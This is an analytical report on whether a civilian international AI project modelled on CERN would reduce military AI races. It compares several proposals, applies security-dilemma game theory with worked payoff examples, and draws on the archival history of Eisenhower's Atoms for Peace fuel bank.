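# Can a civilian international AI project reduce the military race in AI?

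## The proposals for a civilian AI project and the question of military demand

A civilian joint AI project is an organisation in which several states build or run advanced AI together under a rule that limits the work to peaceful purposes. No such organisation yet trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The proposal is often called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954 and whose convention bars it from work for military requirements. Chatham House, a London policy institute, bases the comparison on the fact that CERN's member states share the cost of machines that none of them could build alone and govern the laboratory through a council in which each state has one vote.

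Cost is the most obvious reason to want something similar in AI. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) projected that the cost of a leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to more than $20 billion, though they warn that the figures are rough. Other supporters care more about safety. Competing companies have little time to test what they build, and a single project with a clear lead could slow down when it needed to. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as human-level AI drew near (reproduced in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

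Another hope is that building AI together might calm governments' fears of what a rival state's AI could do to them. Whether it would depends on what happens to military demand. A peaceful-use clause in a joint project's charter or contract bars military use of what the project produces, but it does not by itself stop a member state from running a separate defence programme, meaning military AI work outside the project. A civilian project might make governments want such programmes less, have no effect on them, or help them advance.

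### One label, several projects

People use "CERN for AI" for quite different things, and the differences bear directly on what a defence ministry would gain or lose.

The most modest proposal for a civilian AI project is a shared institute for safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing resources and access to advanced models. Chatham House points out that such an institute would probably not control the most capable systems and would need permission from companies to study them. The institute would offer armies little and would not take anything away from them.

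Plans at the other extreme would create a monopoly. *We can prevent AI disaster* proposes the Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the world's only facility for high-risk research on advanced AI, with such work illegal everywhere else. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) outlines a related scheme in which one facility would train frontier models, an inspection agency would supervise how it shared them, and only countries that accepted verifiable limits could import large numbers of AI chips. These plans might well suppress military programmes, but mainly through prohibition, so they offer little insight into what sharing alone would achieve.

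Other proposals are for bloc-level projects, which admit only allies and may include defence work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes an American-led partnership of this sort. Abecassis and colleagues, who want mid-sized powers to pool their resources, list stronger military capabilities among the benefits.

### Three designs and their treatment of military use

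In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, makes the proposal closest to the definition above. He wants a collaboration that develops AI "for global and civilian uses" and eventually becomes the world's leading developer. A small coalition of companies and countries would start by building chips and data centres secure enough to resist theft. It would then work on safety and agree a plan for scaling, carry out that plan, and finally distribute the results, often as weaker versions of the best model. The United States would take part early, ideally as leader, and Brundage hopes that all countries, including China, would eventually join.

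He writes "I'm not sure" about military uses and calls them one of the hardest parts of the plan. He suggests that military AI below the frontier might continue under arms control agreements, for instance on lethal autonomous weapons, and that the project's own technology might help to verify them. Alternatively, the project might admit military work that is restricted to defence and spread around the world so that no attacker gains an edge in any region, though this would give up the rule that the project be civilian.

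Brundage also suggests that members could spend less on military AI, because their adversaries' capabilities would shrink as a share of the world total. But he worries that a country with a secret AI project might use its votes to slow the collaboration down while its own project caught up. He also accepts that the collaboration could pass some technology to intelligence services, provided the participants still regarded the collaboration as neutral.

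Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue for a joint lab but do not ask that it be civilian. They start from the danger that the winner of the race might gain unassailable military dominance, which would give a state that saw itself falling behind a motive to attack before that happened. They call disarmament, the traditional answer, a "nonstarter" because a state that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicine and economic growth that the same models would bring, whereas building fewer missiles frees money for schools and hospitals.

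Goldstein and Salib's solution relies on the fact that copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader in an AI race could let the laggard catch up at once by handing over its model. But the laggard might not trust the leader to hand over its best one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the US and Chinese governments jointly back the best laboratory in the world, formed by merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one. As long as no other laboratory is ahead of it, each state knows that it is receiving the most advanced model. Each would get its own fine-tuned version, and the two would split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a state that can run only one ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival gains little from having the same model.

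This design tries to prevent either side from gaining an advantage by letting both armed forces use whatever the laboratory makes. That works only while the laboratory stays ahead of anything either state could build alone, and each state could use the laboratory's best model as a starting point for private improvements. Even with the same models, the two forces could remain unequal, because a military with more drones, better sensors or better data would get more out of the same software.

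The European design comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) describes an institution for "trustworthy" general-purpose AI that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Its founding members would be EU and associated European states, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would have to improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one".

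Neither the proposed mission statement nor the list of legal requirements contains a peaceful-use clause. The design instead manages military relevance through secrecy. Research with both civilian and military uses, known as dual-use research, would go to an upper security tier, where in-house teams would work with very little outside collaboration. Petropoulos and colleagues give the example of AI advances in cybersecurity, which could also help attackers. Full members would have access to the upper tier's models, and scientists would take techniques back to their home institutions, which Petropoulos and colleagues count as a benefit. Early models would be open-weight, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run them. More dangerous models would be licensed to qualified firms, and the most dangerous would stay on the institution's own servers. These rules determine who may obtain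 a model, but not what a member's armed forces may do with it.

An earlier report from the same think tank, *CERN for AI*, is more open about defence. In it, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues connect the project to the EU's Common Security and Defence Policy, expect it to support responses to cyberwarfare, and recommend bets on defensive technology like those made by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

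The choice of legal form also matters, because CERN's ban on military work is written into its treaty. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a Joint Undertaking, an EU structure for public-private research, because founding a treaty organisation takes years. A European association of AI laboratories, quoted in the Science|Business article *The European Commission is playing with words*, puts the treaty first among the reasons for CERN's success. Founders who chose a faster legal form would need to put any ban on military work somewhere else.

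### What armed forces want from AI

Militaries want AI for several jobs. It can search satellite images and intercepted messages for intelligence, compare courses of action in planning, and find weaknesses in an enemy's software or repair one's own. It can guide weapons that choose and engage targets with little human involvement. It can also predict which parts and supplies a unit will need, a job that takes up a great deal of any army's effort.

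Militaries also want sovereign control, meaning the ability to run, alter and use a system without a supplier's or partner's permission. Abecassis and colleagues argue that defence planning should not rely on models to which access may be revoked, and note that the licence for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military applications. A joint project with a strict peaceful-use clause would also refuse to supply militaries, and a stricter clause would give them more reason to build or buy systems elsewhere.

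Some of these uses could benefit rivals at the same time. Two armies can both lose fewer lorries to bad maintenance, and two neighbours are both safer if their warning systems raise fewer false alarms. But two rivals cannot both have a military advantage, because that means being stronger than the other. Suppose their military AI capabilities are *a* and *b*, and a joint project adds the same amount *x* to each. Both become more capable, but the gap between them is still *a* − *b*, and either could still improve its position by adding something that the other lacks.

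Military demand could still change, depending largely on why a state wants to be ahead. The US-China laboratory proposal relies on the idea that a government that mainly fears falling behind may be satisfied with guaranteed access to the same technology as its rival. Such access will not satisfy a government that wants to be able to coerce its rival. Governments seldom admit to wanting this, and outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from a fear of falling behind.

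### Three possible outcomes and their signs

A civilian project could affect military work in three ways. It may reduce military demand. It may cause displacement, where military work moves out of the shared project and continues elsewhere. Or it may cause spillover, where knowledge, staff, material or models from civilian work make a military programme cheaper or faster.

| Outcome | Why it might happen | What one would expect to observe |
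|---|---|---|
| Military demand falls | Members fear their rivals less, or find parity good enough | Military spending in the field drops below its earlier trend; ministries cancel or postpone programmes; members cut back more than similar non-members; internal papers give the joint project as a reason |
| Displacement | Members still want an advantage, and the peaceful-use clause sends them elsewhere for it | Military budgets hold steady or grow after the project begins; new defence laboratories and supplier contracts appear; leaders approve civilian sharing and military expansion side by side |
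| Spillover | The same knowledge and tools serve both purposes | Armed forces use the project's products or hire its staff; members reach military milestones sooner or more cheaply than similar non-members |

Displacement and spillover can easily occur together, since a separate defence programme is well placed to use whatever spills over from the civilian one. Spillover can also be legal. China's policy of military-civil fusion, for example, aims to make civilian technology, firms and researchers available to the armed forces, and military resources available to the civilian sector. A scientist who returned from a joint project to a Chinese laboratory would bring the training home legally.

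Military budgets alone can mislead. A member's military spending might drop because its government no longer wanted an edge, or because the civilian project had already paid for the expensive part. Only the first supports the peace argument, and telling them apart requires evidence of what the armed forces could do as well as what they spent. The states readiest to sign a peaceful-use clause may also be those that already had little appetite for weapons before the project began. Others may refrain from building weapons because of a security guarantee, a stronger state's promise to defend them, which can reduce their need for weapons of their own. Comparing members with non-members helps with some of these problems. Internal records of leaders' thinking also help, mainly by showing motives, though statistical studies are generally better for estimating average effects.

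### Why history comes into it

With no civilian AI project to observe, much of the evidence has to come from older technologies. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) argues that the early nuclear age is a useful comparison even if AI does not resemble nuclear weapons, because both raised strategic questions that existing ideas could not answer. The RAND Corporation and affiliated researchers took about fifteen years to work out concepts such as deterrence and second-strike capability.

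The history of nuclear energy and space bears directly on this question because governments shared civilian technology or ran joint missions in these fields while their military programmes continued. Historians can now read many of the internal papers. Brundage accepts that his plan has much in common with the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to place atomic energy under an international authority, and that it might fail in the same way.

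One reason the older cases are a limited guide is that software can be copied. When fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb, is moved to a weapons workshop, it is missing from the reactor store. Safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to detect diversion from civilian to military use, depend on that fact. Rockets can also be counted. But a model can be stolen or repurposed by copying it, which leaves the original in place. The easy copying that makes equal sharing attractive to Goldstein and Salib therefore also makes a peaceful-use clause hard to police. Chips are a partial exception, since a model is of little use without the hardware to run it, and Brundage notes that chip production depends on a few suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of one essential machine.

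The other difference is that private firms lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of the atomic bomb and the long-range rocket. Brundage finds some hope in this, because a technology that starts in companies brings in different interests and ways of thinking from one that starts in a weapons programme. But it also gives defence ministries another supplier, and several leading developers already hold defence contracts. A state that signed a peaceful-use clause could still buy a comparable model from a company, which no one could do with plutonium in 1955.

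Both differences probably make displacement and spillover easier for AI than they were for nuclear energy or rockets. Cold War cases in which military work continued alongside civilian sharing therefore apply to AI fairly well. A case in which sharing did reduce military demand would have to be applied more carefully, because the reduction might have depended on material that inspectors could weigh and on governments that had no other supplier.

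## What strategic theory predicts when civilian work is shared and military work is not

Two governments can both be content with the world as it is and still end up in an arms race. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to protect its imports, but the same fleet could seize German colonies and stop German trade, whatever the British intended. Because no higher authority can enforce states' promises, a government has to worry about what its neighbour's next leaders might want as well as what the present ones say.

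Jervis thought that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence and whether preparations for the two look different. If a country can offset each dollar of its rival's attacking forces for less than a dollar, an arms race tends to die down, because each reaction is smaller than the last. If attack is easier, the race can keep going, and in a crisis both sides have a reason to strike first. When defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, a state can defend itself without alarming its neighbours as much. A state that builds fortresses, for example, usually alarms them less than one that builds tanks, because fortresses cannot be used to invade.

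Jervis called it "doubly dangerous" when attack has the advantage over defence and preparations for the two look alike. States that want only safety then buy the same weapons as aggressors, and may feel they have to use them first. He found no perfect historical case, but thought Europe before 1914 came close.

Some military AI probably belongs in this category. The same model that finds flaws in software can help to repair a power grid's computers or to attack them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that attackers have a strong advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Warning systems are less of a concern, since Jervis counted them as purely defensive.

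In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) disputes part of this account, arguing that states are worst off when offence has a moderate advantage. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but tend to be short and less destructive. In the middle range, states pay for large forces to deter attack, and the wars that still break out are long and destructive. A shift towards offence might therefore do the most harm before it has gone very far.

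### Telling civilian work from military work

A peaceful-use clause also requires governments to tell civilian work from military work. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have a theory of when states can do this well enough to reach an arms control agreement, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies it to AI. If the military and civilian forms of a technology look alike, inspectors must look closely to catch cheating. If the technology is also spread through a country's armed forces and economy, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Agreement is hardest when both are true, because an inspection good enough to catch cheating reveals more than governments will tolerate.

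Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's forces, so inspections reveal little about its aircraft or tanks. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies and found five in recent decades, including drones and cyber weapons, that were both hard to tell apart from civilian technology and hard to inspect without exposing other military secrets. States agreed to ban only one of the five in that period, biological weapons, and the ban had serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems too.

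Civilian and military work can become easier or harder to tell apart. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, many missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets did not, and the United States could accept limits without demanding inspections.

Katzke and Futerman hope for something similar with superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work. But they think a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and that nothing else in the economy would depend on it until it was finished. They concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use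 far fewer chips. Companies also build very large data centres for commercial products, and satellite images do not show what the owners are training in them.

A joint project could help with this if it did all of its members' frontier training. Jervis notes that a transport link alarms other states more when it has no commercial value. Similarly, a member that built a second giant data centre for training would struggle to explain why. But most of the proposals let companies train their own models, so the member would have an innocent explanation.

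### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, belong to a civilian joint project that is worth 10 to each. Either can also run a separate defence programme, which costs 4. If only one state has a programme, it gains a military advantage worth 6 and its rival loses 6. If both have one, the advantages cancel. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B has no defence programme | B has a defence programme |
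|---|---|---|
| **A has no defence programme** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A has a defence programme** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and 12 by building (10 − 4 + 6). If B builds, A gets 4 by holding back (10 − 6) and 6 by building (10 − 4). Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by building, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both build and get 6 each, although each would have got 10 if both had held back.

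Officials reasoned this way long before game theory. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 on whether to extend a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. If Britain and Russia both built railways there, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. The memo therefore favoured building. As Jervis points out, it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

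If the joint project is worth 100 instead of 10, A chooses between 100 and 102 when B holds back, and between 94 and 96 when B builds. Building still leaves A better off by 2, because A receives the project's benefits either way. Soviet diplomats raised a similar objection in the 1950s to an American plan for a shared bank of fissile material, which would have let the arms race continue. Jervis also thinks trade is rarely enough to prevent war between large economies. For example, the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War.

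Working together on a civilian project might change how governments see each other, and Jervis allows that states can come to value each other's wellbeing. But in the example, this change would reduce the military race only if it lowered the 6, since raising the 10 would have no effect.

The numbers stand for things that are hard to measure. The 10 includes economic growth, new medicines and the savings from sharing a training run that might cost billions. The 4 is the price of chips, staff, data and secure buildings for military work. The 6 is what a government thinks it would gain from a military lead, such as a stronger hand in a crisis or fewer losses in a war. That gain may be small even when the lead is large, since a state with more or better weapons cannot always use them to win territory or concessions.

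If the advantage is worth only 3, neither state builds. If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and 9 by building. If B builds, A gets 7 by holding back and 6 by building. Strong defences or a settled border dispute might reduce the advantage's value this far.

But the civilian project can undo this result. Suppose that it trains engineers and produces models that a defence ministry can adapt, and that this spillover cuts the cost of a military programme from 4 to 2. If B holds back, A now gets 11 by building and 10 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 8 by building and 7 by holding back. Both states therefore build again and get 8 each. The project has caused a race that would not otherwise have happened, yet neither state has a reason to close it, because they would lose benefits worth 10. Jervis gives a similar warning when he advises a state to increase what its rival gains from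 cooperation. His advice assumes that the gains will not make the rival more dangerous later.

### Expulsion as a penalty

The project's benefits affect military decisions if a state can lose them by building. Suppose, with the original numbers, that if a state builds, the other members expel it with probability *p* and it loses the whole 10. Building still brings 2, but it now carries an expected loss of 10*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above 0.2. A more valuable project now helps, because if membership were worth 20, a probability above 0.1 would be enough.

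A member is expelled only if someone detects its military programme, which is largely a technical problem, and the other members then act on what they know. If inspectors would find a secret programme half the time and members would expel the offender in a third of those cases, the probability of expulsion, *p*, is about 0.17, which is too low.

Members might well hesitate to expel a state that supplies much of the money or most of the chips, because losing it would damage the project for everyone else. A two-member project could not survive an expulsion. Jervis recalls that Charles de Gaulle won concessions from France's partners by threatening to break up the Common Market, and a powerful member of an AI project could do much the same. An expelled state would also keep copies of any models it already had. If it lost only 5 of the 10 by being expelled, *p* would have to exceed 0.4.

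### States that fear losing more than they want to win

The original example gives a lead and a deficit equal weight, but a cautious government might care much more about the deficit. Suppose its own lead adds 3 to its payoff, its rival's lead subtracts 6 and a programme costs 4. If the rival holds back, the government gets 10 by holding back and 9 by building. If the rival builds, the government gets 4 by holding back and 6 by building. It therefore does best by making the same choice as its rival.

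Jervis describes this kind of game with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. The hunters eat best if they all stay to trap the stag, but each will chase a rabbit if he thinks the others will. With the numbers above, a government should hold back as long as it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its rival is building.

A civilian project has its best chance of calming a military race if it makes each government more confident that the other has no secret programme. Joint staff and shared accounts could do this. Jervis thinks inspections and a series of small exchanges build such confidence, because each side can see how the other behaves before it risks much. But a government that knew how much easier the project had made military work might trust its rival less.

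Katzke and Futerman believe that the race to superintelligence is already a game of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is more than eight in nine. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back.

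The result depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman rate this gain as low because they think racing could provoke a war, produce an AI that nobody can control, or give a handful of people enough power to end democracy at home. A government that doubted those dangers would expect to gain much more from racing alone, and would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. Even a government that took them seriously might race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It would build one if it considered those outcomes equally bad.

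### Would sharing the best model remove the advantage?

Goldstein and Salib propose a US-China laboratory to reduce the value of a lead, which is 6 in the example. If sharing the best model brought that value below 4, neither state would build. For this to work, the laboratory would have to stay ahead, and military strength would have to come mainly from the model.

Goldstein and Salib propose keeping the laboratory ahead by having it offer the highest pay and by channeling both governments' AI investment into it. A government could still divert some money in secret, and automated research might make even a short secret effort very valuable. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. They note that even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, ten years of AI development would take one year. At that speed, a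 government that took the shared model and improved it privately for six weeks would gain more than a year of progress at the old pace.

The plan to split computing power equally could make this easier, because the chips that run models for hospitals can also run automated researchers. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that advantage may come to depend less on scarce experts and more on computing power. When attempts take few resources, it can be worth using an AI system on a problem even if each attempt is far less likely to succeed than a good human team. An equal split would also require the United States to give up a lead. The country has more than 4,000 data centres to China's roughly 400, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The institute considers this lead less decisive than it looks, partly because Washington agreed in December 2025 to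 let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

Leaks help the joint laboratory because they make a private lead harder to keep. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy much of what a publicly released model does by collecting its answers, without breaking into any military system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that present cybersecurity cannot stop states from stealing models. But if models leak this easily, rivals already have some of the equality that the joint laboratory is supposed to provide.

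The assumption that military strength comes mainly from the model looks weaker, at least for current systems. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, expect powerful models to become ubiquitous and think the advantage will go to the military that is best at gathering data, building models from it and getting them into its systems. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, similarly blames America's difficulties in adapting to military AI on institutions rather than the technology.

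Figures in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, suggest that the supply of missiles also limits the military value of better AI. Pentagon data put one 38-day campaign at 13,000 strikes, or about 340 a day. Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, claims to have since raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. If both figures are right, software can choose targets much faster than the campaign's forces were hitting them, so a larger stock of missiles may now be worth more than better software.

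Sharing a model would leave advantages of this kind in place. It could also make them cheaper to pursue, since each defence ministry would get an excellent model without paying to develop it. In the worked example, a lower cost is enough to make both states build.

### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Some strategists think AI could one day matter far more than missile stocks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their belief that advanced AI will lead to new weapons, perhaps including cyberattacks that completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and that these will give the AI's owner a "decisive strategic advantage". The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it plausible that a lead of a few months would be enough.

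Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of superiority. A state might subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" by overcoming nuclear deterrence as well. AI that could suddenly locate a rival's submarines would be especially dangerous, because it would threaten the weapons that let both sides wait in a crisis. Jervis thought submarine-launched missiles were relatively reassuring because they could retaliate for an attack but were of little use for destroying the other side's submarines.

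In the worked example, a civilian project cannot survive on its own if a military advantage is worth more than 14. Above that value, a state gains by building even if it is certain to be expelled, because the advantage exceeds the sum of the 4 it spends on the programme and the 10 it loses with membership.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them, first by covert means such as hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They mention a "CERN for AI" only briefly, as a less popular variant of the strategy of giving one project a monopoly on advanced AI. Their main objection to that strategy is that rivals would attack an American superintelligence project rather than accept its dominance. This objection also applies to a project run by a bloc that excludes China, but it is much weaker if China is a member.

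According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought a very sudden leap in military power and also defeated nuclear deterrence. If the gains were gradual, other states could start their own projects and keep up. *Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that a small lead would be decisive. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but a rival would probably have something only slightly worse. The paper also describes the view that military strength will continue to depend mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones.

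There is good evidence that armed forces are slow to absorb AI. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that the American military's systems are mostly narrow tools that help people process data, and identifies eight obstacles to wider use, including military culture, bureaucracy and testing. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that Britain introduced the first tanks but Germany used them better in the next war, and that a missile shield designed by a superintelligence would still need factories to build it.

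Steckler's evidence, however, is about present systems in a large peacetime bureaucracy, so it cannot rule out a sudden change later. It also applies more to drones than to cyberattacks, which need no production line. AI's military effects could be gradual in one field and abrupt in another. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even "wonder-weapons" would give a significant advantage but would not remove the constraints that keep powerful states from turning military strength into the political results they want.

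Both views pose a problem for supporters of a joint project. If AI is decisive, most of the military value probably lies in the model, as Goldstein and Salib's argument requires, but members will be very strongly tempted to leave with a copy of the latest version. If AI's effects are gradual, the project is easier to hold together, but its members will keep competing over data, weapons and training.

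### What theory cannot settle

No theory can determine how much a government values a lead, and a government that values it at 3 may sign the same charter and make the same speeches about peace as one that values it at 6. A state is also not really a single player, because defence ministries and their suppliers may want a programme for reasons of their own. Jervis notes that such pressure makes restraint harder even for a country with no wish to expand.

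Leaders' beliefs about the military balance can matter more than the balance itself. Before 1914, Europe's leaders thought that attack had a great advantage, and they mobilised accordingly. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis argues that if they had known, they would have hurried to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. Leaders could also overestimate or underestimate the value of a lead in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a very high value for a lead if he means it literally. But it also considers the possibility that superintelligence will develop slowly enough for states to adapt.

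Official language is also a poor guide to what governments expect. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the US government now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general. A budget line with that name may therefore pay for ordinary software.

The two states in the example choose only once, but real governments choose repeatedly, and a state may hold back today to encourage its rival to hold back tomorrow. A project that released one model at a time would suit this kind of bargaining. But *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. A government that believes whoever gets there first will dominate everyone else has little reason to protect its reputation for the next round.

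## Archival evidence on Atoms for Peace: the shared bank and the growing arsenals

Many internal American papers on early atomic policy are now public, and they give some idea of how much the government valued a military lead. They date from years when the United States repeatedly offered to share atomic energy, or to stop making material for bombs, while its own arsenal grew from nine bombs to more than 20,000.

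In 1946, Under-Secretary of State Dean Acheson and a group of advisers under David Lilienthal and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drew up a plan for controlling atomic energy. They wrote that its peaceful and military development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* recounts that they did not trust any country to develop atomic power by itself, because even a mainly peaceful programme might supply material for bombs. Under their plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would therefore manage the work for all countries. Among today's AI proposals, the Multilateral AGI Consortium comes closest to this plan, since it too would forbid dangerous work anywhere else.

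President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations that June, and Baruch made it tougher. Under his version, the authority could impose sanctions even for minor breaches, and no country could veto the punishment of major ones. The United States would keep its nine bombs until control and inspection were working. The Soviet Union had been racing to build its own bomb for four years, and its leaders saw the plan as an attempt to freeze the American lead. They also objected to foreign control over any part of their economy. Their ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, with a less intrusive control body to follow.

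Each order of steps left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its plants while only America had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, America would give up its bombs before it knew whether the Soviet Union was making any. Even if both governments preferred a world without bombs, they might have refused on those terms, as in the stag hunt. NuclearPolicy101 (2025), a course on nuclear policy, attributes the failure partly to the planners' thinking mainly about the destruction of cities, which led them to want very tight controls but also made them too afraid of the Soviets to agree on any.

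### The design of the fuel bank

By 1953 the Soviet Union had the bomb, and officials in Washington worried about when it would have enough bombs to attack. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) traces this worry to NSC 68, a 1950 strategy paper that predicted a Soviet attack once Moscow could destroy America's 100 largest cities. NSC 68 assumed that half the Soviet bombs would reach their targets, so it put the danger point at 200 bombs, a number it predicted the Soviet Union would reach by mid-1954. In January 1953, a panel under Oppenheimer thought that 600 bombs might be enough to ruin the American economy, and that the Soviet Union could have that many within a few years.

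President Eisenhower thought of a response that August while on holiday in Denver, the same month the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its power from a thermonuclear reaction. According to Hewlett and Holl's official account, *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, he had an aide pass the idea on 10 September to Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, and to the speechwriter C. D. Jackson. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union could each give the United Nations "X Kilograms of fissionable material" for peaceful purposes.

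Eisenhower presented the finished plan to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The governments "principally involved" would contribute uranium and fissile material from their stocks to a new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in proportions they would settle privately. The agency would store this material and distribute it as fuel, above all to produce electricity in poor countries. It would lack the powers of ownership and punishment that, in the Arms Control Association's view, had doomed Baruch's proposed authority.

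Strauss had suggested protecting the deposits by dissolving them and storing the solution in underground tanks somewhere remote, such as Ascension Island in the South Atlantic. The solution would be so dilute that a thief would need a supertanker full to make one bomb.

Strauss's version of the plan had been stricter in other ways. The deposits would have stayed in their tanks, all uranium and thorium mines would have closed for ten years, and each country would have kept only one plutonium reactor, to make isotopes for research. Eisenhower's speech left out the closures and proposed putting the deposited material to use. Three weeks later Robert Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote in *Atomic Control Plan* (1953) that full control had to cover the production of atomic material, including secret production, as well as its storage and use. The bank would have stored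 part of the existing stock and tracked what happened to that part, but both countries could have gone on making bomb material as fast as they liked.

### What Washington expected to gain

Strauss thought that any agreement had to be "clearly and unequivocally advantageous" to the United States, and that a proposal should benefit the country even if the Soviet Union refused. The bank, which Eisenhower and his staff called "Baruch by the backdoor", seemed to meet both conditions. According to NuclearPolicy101, America had so much more fissile material, and so many more plants to make it, that it could contribute without losing its superiority. The Soviet Union would have to contribute so much of its smaller stock that it could never build up enough for a knockout blow. If it stayed out, it would disappoint the developing countries that wanted the fuel.

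Equal deposits favoured the leader because they raised the ratio between the two stockpiles. In 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter put the American stockpile advantage at ten to one. If America had 100 units of fissile material and the Soviet Union had 10, and each deposited 5, America would have 95 left and the Soviet Union 5. The gap would still be 90 units, but the ratio would rise from 10:1 to 19:1. In the 1960s Washington offered to contribute 60 units for every 40 from the Soviet Union. Even at that rate, deposits of 6 and 4 units would leave America with 94 and the Soviet Union with 6, a ratio of almost 16:1. To keep the ratio at 10:1, America would have had to deposit ten times as much as the Soviet Union.

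The same calculation could apply to an AI project that asked its members for equal amounts of computing power. The Modern War Institute's count of data centres is also about ten to one in America's favour, though a count is a poor measure of their size. A chip that a member sets aside for joint work cannot be used for anything else, which is also true of uranium but not of a shared model.

American officials were fairly open about this motive. In 1956 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Congress that the programme and a related plan to halt production were attractive mainly because they would help keep the Soviet Union from building a stockpile large enough for "a completely devastating attack". The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

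Eisenhower's alarm about the bomb also seems to have been real. According to the Eisenhower Presidential Library, he felt a moral imperative to warn the world. Hewlett and Holl report that a week after his election in 1952, he learned that the first hydrogen device had erased a Pacific island, and told the commission's messenger that there was no need "for us to build enough destructive power to destroy everything". But he evidently thought he could reduce the danger and stay ahead at the same time. In October 1953, weeks before the speech, he approved a strategy that relied on a "massive atomic capability" to deter the Soviet Union and made nuclear weapons as available for use in war as any other munitions.

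### Objections from Strauss and from Moscow

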